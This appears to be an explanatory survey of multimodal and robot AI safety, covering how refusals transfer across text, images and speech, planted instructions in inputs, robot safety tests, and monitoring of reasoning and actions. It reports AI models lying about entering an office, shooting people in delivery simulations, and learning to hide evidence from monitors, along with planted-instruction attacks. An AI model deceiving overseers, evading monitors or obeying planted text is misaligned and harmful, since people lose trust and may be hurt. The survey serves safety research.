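The formula for ignored images also applies to ignored instructions. A model can gain at most $I(A; \ell \mid o)$ from the instruction, where *o* is the camera image, ℓ is the instruction and *A* is the robot's movement. If every training scene comes with only one task, the image already determines the movement and the gain is zero. If ten equally common tasks share a scene and require different movements, the gain can reach log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Developers can make the instruction informative by recording several tasks in each scene.

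Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of the tasks separately. Before the changes, $\pi_0$ succeeded 94.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, 97.1%. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) later tested a model that describes movements relative to the observed scene instead of in fixed coordinates. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| What changed | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA-OFT | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
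|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 59.7 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 82.1 |

$\pi_0$'s 70.4% for object layout covers both scenes where the researchers only added extra objects and scenes where they moved the target. The extra objects had little effect on $\pi_0$, while moving the target hurt its performance far more. This mix may explain why the score seems to contradict $\pi_0$'s collapse in LIBERO-PRO.

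OpenVLA-OFT's good score for changed wording is misleading too. When Fei and colleagues gave the model a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. Success fell almost to zero when they changed the target in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and the robot usually still went for the original object.

Newer models have reduced some of these failures. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its world-action model succeeded 96.2% of the time with a changed starting pose and 91.2% with changed wording. Its method doesn't solve the problems caused by changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate planner interprets the instruction, so the part that controls movement never receives the reworded instruction. That model scored 88.6% with changed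 wording, no worse than with the original instructions, but still had trouble when objects were in unfamiliar places.

A robot that ignores its instructions is unaffected by a paraphrase, so high scores on paraphrased instructions don't prove that these models follow them. Changing the requested object from soup to tomato sauce is a better test, because the robot succeeds only if it acts differently.

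## Does safety training given in text hold for images, sound and actions?

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually do this with text alone. But a user can make a request with a photo or a voice message, or ask for a picture or a movement instead of words.

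Refusals learned from text should carry over to images, sound and actions if training ties them to harmful content and the model represents that content similarly across modalities. They may not carry over if training ties them to particular wording. Janus-Pro, for example, refused to draw feet but often complied when the prompt used a rare phrase for them.

### What text examples leave open

A small example shows why text alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a model represents each request *h* with three numbers. The first is 1 if the content is harmful, the second is 1 if it is harmless, and the third is −1 for text and 1 for an image. The model refuses when this score is positive:

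$$s = w \cdot h - b$$

Training on text could produce any of these three rules:

| *w* | *b* | Harmful text | Harmless text | Harmful image | Harmless image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| (4, 0, −2) | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| (4, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 6 | 2 |

All three rules give the same scores on text, so the training loss is the same whichever one the model learns. The first rule transfers perfectly, the second lets the harmful image through, and the third also refuses the harmless image.

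Attaching a blank image to a request can make a real model either more or less ready to refuse. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this on harmless and harmful requests, using signal detection theory to separate a model's ability to tell the two kinds apart from its readiness to refuse. The blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. To see what such a shift does, suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and its scores follow bell curves. Making the threshold stricter by half a standard deviation would raise these rates to 96% and 22%, and making it looser by the same amount would lower them to 78% and 4%.

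The shift also occurred when the image came after the request. A causal mask prevents the request's tokens from attending to a later image, so their vectors stayed the same. The image must therefore have affected the decision to refuse rather than the model's reading of the request. Blocking later tokens from attending to the image removed all or part of the shift in most of the models.

### Harmful requests in pictures

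Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, concluded instead that refusal depends mainly on the written request. They tested ten open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful intentions, combining eight image conditions with three kinds of written question. When the written question was harmful, the models refused on average 92.6% of the time without an image, 92.5% with a blank image and 90.9% with a harmful image.

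The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Adding a blank image raised one model's refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6% and lowered another's from 79.2% to 71.8%, changes that mostly offset each other in the average. The other eight models already refused more than 90% of the requests without an image, so a stricter threshold for refusal could have raised their rates by less than 10 points.

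Refusals became less reliable when the harmful meaning was only in the image. Li and colleagues asked the models to list the steps of the activity shown, without naming it. The table gives refusal rates in per cent:

| Model | Harmful request as text, no image | Harmful picture, neutral question | Harmful words in a picture, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 92.6 | 65.3 | 87.5 |
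| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning version | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

The models seem to read words in a picture and then apply much of what they learned from text. A picture of an activity can have an innocent interpretation that an explicit request rules out, so the lower rate for pictures isn't purely a safety failure. But unclear pictures can't fully explain the difference between the two Qwen3.5 versions, because both received the same pictures. Reasoning may have led the model to more innocent interpretations.

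To find out what produces the refusals, Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that cause them. They set one neuron *n* at a time to its average value on safe requests and measured how far the probability of starting the answer with a refusal fell:

$$\Delta P_n = P_{\text{refuse}}(\text{normal}) - P_{\text{refuse}}(n \text{ set to its safe average})$$

Other neurons can take over when one is disabled, so the team repeated the search after disabling those it had already found. For text, the repeated search found an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search. For images, it found at most nine neurons, and disabling them had no consistent effect.

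The pattern held in the models that their makers call natively multimodal, so joint training doesn't seem to be enough to give images the same protection as text. But a drop of only 9 points in the least affected model means that other parts of the network also produce refusals. The study also leaves out the original language models, before image training, so it measures the effect of attaching an image to a request but not whether image training weakened the models' existing refusals.

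How often a model refuses also depends on the kind of answer it has to give. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about an image with harmful requests to locate something in it. Every model tested refused much less often when it had to give a location. This is a concern for agents, because a model that operates a computer or directs a robot arm often has to output a position.

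### Removing knowledge in one modality

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model lose specific knowledge or behaviour. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) was an early test of whether unlearning carries over from text to images. The researchers trained only on text and left the visual parameters frozen. According to Balaji and colleagues, this greatly reduced harmful answers to image inputs on seven datasets, but the study covered one family of models and tested transfer only from text to images.

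Balaji and colleagues tested both directions in three older models. These connect images to the language model in different ways: LLaVA-1.5 through a small projection network, InstructBLIP through learned queries like BLIP-2's, and IDEFICS through cross-attention like Flamingo's. The training loss has three terms:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_h) + L_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_r) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta;\, x_n)$$

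$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss. The first term makes the harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful request $x_h$ less likely, and the second makes a refusal $y_r$ more likely. The third penalises the model for departing from a frozen copy of itself on ordinary inputs $x_n$.

After models were trained on text to unlearn harmful behaviour, harmful images produced harmful answers only 0.4% of the time. When the unlearning used images instead, harmful text still produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. The low figure for images was misleading, because 58 to 69% of the suppressed behaviour came back when the request appeared as writing inside a picture. The training had mostly taught the models to refuse certain inputs without removing the harmful knowledge.

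This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose models refused text shown in images more often than the images themselves. Differences between the models are a likely reason, since newer systems have had more training in reading text in images, and their makers' safety training differs from this unlearning procedure.

Balaji and colleagues also found a partial remedy that doesn't require training on harmful examples in the second modality. They used a small set of such examples only to find the transformer blocks that most influence transfer, then concentrated the unlearning on those blocks. In LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the success rate of harmful text after unlearning on images from 13.9% to 1.4%.

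### Speech

There is less evidence on speech, and it is mixed. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares spoken and written versions of the same prompts. Microsoft's Phi4 gave more toxic answers to speech and Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text, although the differences were small. In both models, refusal rates varied a lot by topic and were higher for drug abuse and financial crime than for some other categories.

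A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful recordings. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for strengthening refusals in audio models, therefore pairs each harmful spoken question with a safe one that differs in as few words as possible.

Models can also refuse to say harmful things aloud. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio refused more than 80% of the time when asked to read harmful text from one dataset, while two conventional speech generators read out everything they were given. This is probably because a speech model built on a language model processes the meaning of a text before speaking it, while a conventional generator only has to pronounce it.

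### Instructions planted in the input

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a sentence that tells AI agents to forward the user's files. The request may be harmless coming from the user, but it is dangerous here because somebody else wrote it. Training a model to refuse harmful content doesn't solve this problem, because the model has to know who gave the instruction.

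A transformer's basic design doesn't reliably record this, because attention combines vectors from the web page and from the user's request with the same formula. Markers like those in harmony help, and careful software can prevent a web page from producing real markers. But the model still has to learn which markers introduce commands and which introduce information, and it may fail to apply what it learned to unfamiliar inputs.

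Images make this harder because a marker can label only the whole image. A screenshot may show the user's document, a program's menu, an advertisement and a stranger's email in one block of patches. The model has to infer from the layout who wrote each part, and outsiders control how their part looks. A voice recording that picks up a television in the background has the same problem, since the app labels all of it as the user's message. A robot could treat any sign in front of its camera as an instruction.

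Companies measure defences by how often planted instructions succeed, but even a low rate can be a serious risk for an agent that reads many pages. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. At 0.1%, the probability is still about 10%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

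### Refusing a sentence and avoiding a movement

An instruction that seems harmless as text can be dangerous when a robot carries it out. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. Refusing would be useless, and obeying too literally could scald the resident. The robot has to control the water temperature, which it can't learn from examples of refusals.

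Many robot models can't refuse in words. When $\pi_0$ runs, it outputs only joint commands, which it learned by imitating people who seldom demonstrated what to avoid. A robot also can't always refuse safely by standing still, for instance while it is pouring hot water. During a 1.6-second chunk of actions like those in *CLIFT*, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second can travel 80 centimetres before the model responds to a child who steps in front of it.

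General models that can refuse in words rarely did so in RoboHarm, a test that the organisation Robocurve published in September 2026. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. The researchers recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were divided equally, each model attempted each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time, and all the other combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials.

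The 97% figure in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) is hard to reconcile with this count, because 22 refusals mean the model did not refuse in at most 93% of trials. Both can be right only if the arms moved in some trials counted as refusals, or if the 97% covers only part of the test.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. As robot controllers, they often misunderstood their surroundings. A model can know that toddlers shouldn't have knives but fail to recognise the knife or the toddler, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

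But poor perception doesn't explain every failure. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often they would happen in a home.

Models can also act dangerously without a harmful request. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models control of a simulated robot with a gun and told them only to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs, which some people might defend. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so a general model controlling a robot doesn't inevitably behave this way. The simulated scenes may have looked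 like a game to the models, which could behave differently with real cameras.

### Safety tests for Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google's tests cover both kinds of safety. For movement, Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and by 43% near people, according to Blanco (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5: el modelo VLA de DeepMind*. These figures come from Google's own evaluation and are given without the underlying rates. They also combine safety with skill, so a robot that got better at gripping objects would score higher even if it collided with people as often as before.

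Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open test of whether robot systems resist unsafe requests that look like routine tasks. EconoTimes reports that Google also gave a resistance rate of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics-ER 2. If both figures come from the same test, the attack success rate fell from 18% to 0.5%. But Google didn't identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Google also used Argon to simulate environments while developing Gemini Robotics 2.5, not to move the robot's arms, so the figure doesn't show how the robot would respond to a disguised request.

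Google DeepMind (2026) introduced an earlier test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July. It examines how a reasoning model coordinates safety measures and deals with uncertainty. That could cover cases such as the bath, where the right response may be to check the temperature or ask a question.

### Training, filters and permission checks

The most direct defence is to include every modality in safety training. In the example with three rules, one harmless image and one harmful image would rule out the two bad rules. Real models need far more examples, and harmful ones that match across modalities are expensive to collect. Adding them doesn't always help. Balaji and colleagues cite research in which methods designed for text alone often did better than basic multimodal ones, and other research in which well-designed joint unlearning beat unlearning in one modality. The quality of the method seems to matter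 as much as the range of data.

A written safety instruction is easier to apply but less precise, because it can make a model far too cautious in one kind of task while barely affecting another. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, one such instruction raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmless questions on one test from 0% to 43.7%. Its refusal rate for harmless requests to locate something rose only from 1.0% to 2.3%.

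Developers can also put a filter on each input and output. A speech filter can check a transcript, and in Qwen3-Omni a filter can change the words before the model speaks them. But filters that each check only one input or output miss harm that arises only from a combination. The sentence "Give her this" and a photo of a kitchen knife are each harmless, but together they may amount to a request for a robot to hand a knife to a toddler. A filter that receives both inputs could catch this, although it may share the main model's weaknesses in perception. More filters also mean more false alarms. If three filters each block 2% of harmless requests independently, together they block almost 6%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) evaluates similar filters for robot agents, but only in a simulator, so its results can't include physical failures.

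Permission checks work on the action instead of the request. A program outside the model can require the user's confirmation before the model sends money or shares a file, whether the instruction came from the user, a photo or a planted sentence. This works even if the model is completely deceived, which makes it the strongest defence against planted instructions. It works best for tool calls, because with a click the program first has to work out which button the model is about to press. Permission checks can miss harmful content in a permitted action, such as a false statement in an email to an approved contact. Users who have to confirm too many actions may also start approving them without reading.

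For robots, the equivalent is a limit on speed, force or reach that the model can't change. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes safety as several imperfect layers covering the meaning of an action, the physical movement and how people operate the robot. Some of these layers still rely on a model's judgement. In one Google example, a model identifies a risk of electric shock in a scene and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this model's average error in locating moments in a video is 0.96 seconds, so a robot would need to act well before the predicted deadline.

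Google's robot models are also designed to stop when a person enters their work area, but Google DeepMind warns that this behavior isn't guaranteed or safety-rated. A separate sensor that stops the arm would work even when the model fails to detect the person, but it couldn't distinguish an arm holding out a spoon from one holding out a knife.

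## Can people and monitors still tell why the model acted?

A sensor can stop a robot arm without any information about why the arm moved. Someone who wants to know whether the model will repeat the mistake needs that information. A monitor, meaning a person or program that checks a model for problems, can look for it in five places:

| | Text-only model | What other modalities add |
|---|---|---|
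| Inputs | text | images, sound, video, a robot's joint readings |
| Reasoning | written text | cropped or generated images |
| Internal activations | vectors for words | vectors for image patches, sounds and commands |
| Actions | messages, tool calls, code | speech and joint movements |
| Effects | changed files and records | objects the robot has moved |

To catch a problem before the model acts, a monitor has to examine the model's reasoning, activations or planned action. Inputs and effects are fairly easy to record, but inputs don't show how the model used them, and effects appear only after the model has acted.

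### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the model in the calendar example writes "The poster says 8 pm" before its tool call, a monitor that also has the photo can catch the misreading before the model creates the entry. The model attends to this text when it produces its next tokens, so the text can influence what it does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that a model that can't solve a task without written reasoning has to write out the necessary steps.

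However, the model can attend to its inputs as well. With *o* for the inputs, *z* for the written reasoning and *a* for the action,

$$p(z, a \mid o) = p(z \mid o)\; p(a \mid z, o)$$

The last factor contains *o* as well as *z*, so a model can learn to go straight from the camera image to the action and ignore its own text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at it.

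A model's written reasoning can match its action without having caused it. If a driving model writes "the light is red, so I will stop" and the car stops, the image alone may have made it stop. To find out, researchers have to replace the text, keep the image the same, and check whether the car still stops.

### Reasoning with images

Some models crop and enlarge part of a picture while they reason, and others draw on it or generate a new one. A monitor that receives only text can't check these steps. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) uses a judge model that compares each generated image with the original and scores it from 1 to 10 on four criteria, including whether it contains made-up details that could mislead the reasoning. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) checks that the picture supports each reasoning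 step before the model may continue.

Even a monitor that can see the images learns little from them if the model ignores them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this with two models that zoom in on pictures, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one test they replaced each crop with a crop of the wrong area, and in another they inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, on questions about small details in large pictures:

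| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Model trained with a new reward | −3.7 | −17.8 |

The researchers blame the usual training reward, which encourages a model to use crops but not to choose the right ones. Their new reward favours small crops that contain enough information to answer the question on their own. This raised the share of answers with sufficient crops to 76%, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner, but the text still had much more influence than the crops. The original picture also stayed in the sequence, so a model could ignore a bad crop and still answer correctly.

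*How and What to Imagine?* (2026) describes a similar test for generated pictures. A model generated a picture to help it reason about space, and the researchers then blocked it from attending to that picture while answering. After standard training, the model largely ignored the picture. It learned to use the picture when training hid some of the original visual evidence from the answer.

Other models clearly respond to intermediate pictures. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,200 visual problems to GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. The models could request edits to the picture, such as a line between two points, and a separate program drew them. When the researchers returned plausible but wrong edits, 33 to 54% of the answers changed, although some might have changed on a second run anyway. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 4.5 points, partly because a wrong answer can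 change to another wrong answer.

The drawings often failed to match the requests even when nobody had tampered with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored about 0.97 for requesting a relevant edit, but the resulting drawings scored only 0.61 for matching the request. A log that contains the requests without the drawings can therefore give a false impression of what the model saw.

### Reasoning in vectors

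Writing out reasoning is slow because the model produces it one token at a time. In latent reasoning, the model skips the choice of a word and uses its final-layer vector $h_k$ directly as the next input:

$$\text{written: } \text{input}_{k+1} = \text{embedding}(\text{chosen token}), \qquad \text{latent: } \text{input}_{k+1} = h_k$$

Latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in vectors instead of words, takes fewer steps but leaves no text to read. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which training doesn't directly supervise these vectors, so they needn't correspond to sentences. Researchers are also developing latent reasoning for robots, as in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026).

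Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning in versions of a text-only model with 1 billion parameters. They inserted the correct answer into some questions as a casual hint and trained the models to rely on such hints. A monitor then had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model answered when the same question had no hint.

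In mathematics, the hint's influence often showed in the written reasoning. The final answer contradicted the last step of the working in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% of the others. Reading the reasoning helped much less on common-sense questions, because a model can write plausible support for many answers to them. The chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in 26% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and 7% of the others.

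Researchers studying latent reasoning tried translating each vector into the words it most resembled. On math problems, this method often produced numbers from the calculation, and a monitor trained on them did about as well as one trained on written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the method mostly produced unreadable fragments.

The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal vectors. A probe on the vectors for the answer was the best monitor in most cases, for both written and latent reasoning, but it was less reliable on a new set of common-sense questions. There, it ranked a case where the model relied on the hint above one where it didn't 76% of the time for the model with written reasoning, and 74% and 53% of the time for two models with latent reasoning. Guessing would score 50%.

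Latent reasoning can therefore still be monitored, but the requirements are different. Probes require access to the model's activations, so a customer who receives only the answers can't use them. They also need labelled examples and may fail on unfamiliar tasks. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the evidence in its text, and that probes are vulnerable to similar evasion.

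### Speech with little reasoning

A voice assistant has little time to reason before it speaks. At 100 tokens a second, writing 300 tokens of reasoning first would make the user wait three seconds longer. If a developer leaves out the reasoning to keep the conversation natural, a monitor without access to the model's activations has only the request and the answer.

A monitor can check the text that Qwen3-Omni writes before it speaks, but a transcript of "That's a great idea" doesn't show whether the speech sounded sincere or sarcastic. If a model produced speech without text, a text monitor would need a speech recogniser, which would add delay and errors. None of the monitoring experiments above tested a speech model, so their results may not apply to speech.

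### Does the movement follow the plan?

A person can read a tool call, but not the 42,000 numbers a minute sent to a two-armed robot that takes 50 commands a second, each with 14 joint values. Some robot models therefore use embodied chain of thought, in which the model, before it moves, writes down a plan, the current subtask, the next motion, and the positions of objects and the gripper. Kadam and Parsa report that this raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points without extra robot data. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 similarly alternates between written reasoning and actions.

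People can also use the plan to correct the robot. Trinh and colleagues report that success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when researchers rewrote embodied chains of thought using human feedback.

A correct plan doesn't guarantee the right movement. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of $\pi_0$ to write plans. On one set of familiar tasks, all its plans were correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

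Trinh and colleagues tested whether the plan influences the movement at all. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a new plan before each chunk of ten commands. All ten simulated tasks took place in the same scene, so the image couldn't show which task the robot should do. The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the plan or both. Each combination had 600 runs:

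| Instruction | Plan | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0 |
| correct | wrong object | −20.8 |
| wrong object | wrong object | −85.8 |
| wrong object | correct | −38.0 |

With a wrong instruction, a correct plan recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points, so the plan affected the movement. The instruction also affected the movement directly, since the robot did better with a correct instruction and a wrong plan than with a wrong instruction and a correct plan. The plan's influence also creates a security risk, because an attacker who can change the plan's text can redirect the robot.

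In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging result with the same model, DeepThinkVLA. They trained a separate monitor to predict, while a model is still writing, whether its reasoning will be correct. When the monitor gives a low score, the software steers the model towards words that the monitor rates more highly. Steering raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding an object from 69% to 90%, but barely changed its success rate across 1,509 simulated runs.

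The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues note that earlier tests found that DeepThinkVLA's movements depended on the object named in the plan but not on the order of steps or spatial terms. In the scene Trinh and colleagues used, only the text could identify the right object, whereas the camera images can show whether the gripper is holding something. DeepThinkVLA's plan is therefore better evidence of which object the robot will reach for than of how it will handle that object.

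In driving, correcting a model's reasoning changed its behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, approached a left turn with a yellow arrow and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted a correct explanation, the planned path slowed to a stop. Steering the model towards correct reasoning raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell by 30.4% on the 300 most difficult of 888 simulated drives.

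As a monitor, the same system agreed with its judge, Claude Opus 5, on 88.9% of explanations. It caught 86.4% of the incorrect ones and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. Since about three quarters of the explanations were correct, 27% of its warnings were false alarms. Each decision took about 2.3 seconds with steering. That delay is acceptable in a simulator but too long for a real car, which would travel over 30 metres in that time at 50 kilometres an hour.

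Foutter and colleagues measured how often a driving model's path matched its stated reason. After training on human driving, the two matched in 43% of cases on German roads. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only an accurate path raised this to 59%, and an added reward for consistent reasoning raised it to 71%. With the added reward, paths were slightly less accurate than when only accuracy was rewarded. The researchers acknowledge that a model could write consistent explanations while computing its path in some other way.

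A harder test used 66 road scenes with hazards such as fires and falling cyclists edited in. The model trained for consistency identified the hazard in its reasoning and planned a suitable path in only 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These counts are too small to show a real advantage. One model trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up.

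### Checking and steering actions directly

If the text is an unreliable guide, a monitor can examine the action before the robot carries it out. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, let a robot model propose 16 movements and choose among them. An action expert generates the movements as continuous commands, and software converts each one into a sequence of *L* tokens $c_1, \ldots, c_L$. The backbone, which has also learned to predict such tokens from recordings of people operating robots, scores each sequence by its average log probability:

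$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(c_i \mid o, c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

Choosing the highest-scoring movement instead of using a single proposal from the same model raised success by an average of 2.7 percentage points in simulation and 17.1 points on familiar tasks with real robots. The method needs extra training and access to the token probabilities, so an outside monitor can't simply add it to a finished product.

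The score measures how closely a movement resembles the recordings, not how safe it is. If the people in the recordings often moved knives quickly past a colleague, a similar movement would score well. A sudden stop to avoid a child might score badly because the recordings contain nothing like it.

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) describes a way for a person to change the model's action tokens. The user presses a key for a direction, and software converts it into FAST tokens and puts them at the start of the model's next action chunk. The model then generates the rest of the chunk. The first few FAST tokens set the overall direction, and the model can still work out the details of the grasp.

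In a test with four blocks around a bowl, one inserted token made the robot pick up the intended block 38% of the time, and two tokens made it do so every time. Inserting more tokens made the robot's path less direct. In trials with seven users, steering raised the success rate from 10.0% to 72.5% on putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% on swapping objects. Steering required no retraining, but the user needs access to the software that generates the tokens. The method also doesn't work directly with action experts such as $\pi_0$'s, which produce continuous commands without tokens.

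This kind of steering lets a person correct a robot without knowing why it chose the wrong object. Finding the cause may require changing the activations themselves, as in the search for neurons that produce refusals. That search found far fewer such neurons for images than for text, so a probe trained on written requests may miss the same problem in a picture.

### Pictures of an intention

More modalities can also make a model easier to oversee. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai et al., 2025) lists drawn paths and goal images among the intermediate outputs of robot models, alongside written plans, code and latent vectors. When the planned path is drawn on a camera image, a person can see that the arm will carry a full cup over a laptop, which a written plan such as "move the cup to the shelf" leaves out.

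Some robot models already produce such pictures. Kadam and Parsa describe MolmoAct, which estimates depth, draws a path that a person can edit, and then generates the movement. A monitor could also compare $\pi_{0.7}$'s images of the next subgoal with the instruction while the robot is still moving toward that subgoal.

Predicting outcomes can also help a robot choose its movements. Wu and colleagues had their model propose several movements, simulated each one, and used a vision-language model to choose the one whose outcome best matched the written plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and beat earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of skills. The vision-language model, acting as a monitor, could check the consequences before the robot moved only because the tests took place in a simulator that predicted them well. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned predictor,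 which might miss a wet floor or a loose handle.

A model may not follow a picture of its plan, just as it may not follow a written plan. In a system like HAMSTER, the model that moves the arm receives the drawn path as an input, but it might rely on the camera image instead. To find out, researchers would have to edit the path and check whether the arm follows it. A path also doesn't show how hard the gripper will squeeze, and a goal image of a cup on a shelf doesn't show what the arm might knock over on the way.

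Pictures are most useful when a monitor has time to act on them. A person can't approve a new image for every one-second chunk, but could approve one subgoal, such as "the knife is in the drawer", before a longer movement begins. During the movement, a program would have to compare the arm's position with the approved path and stop the arm if it strays too far.
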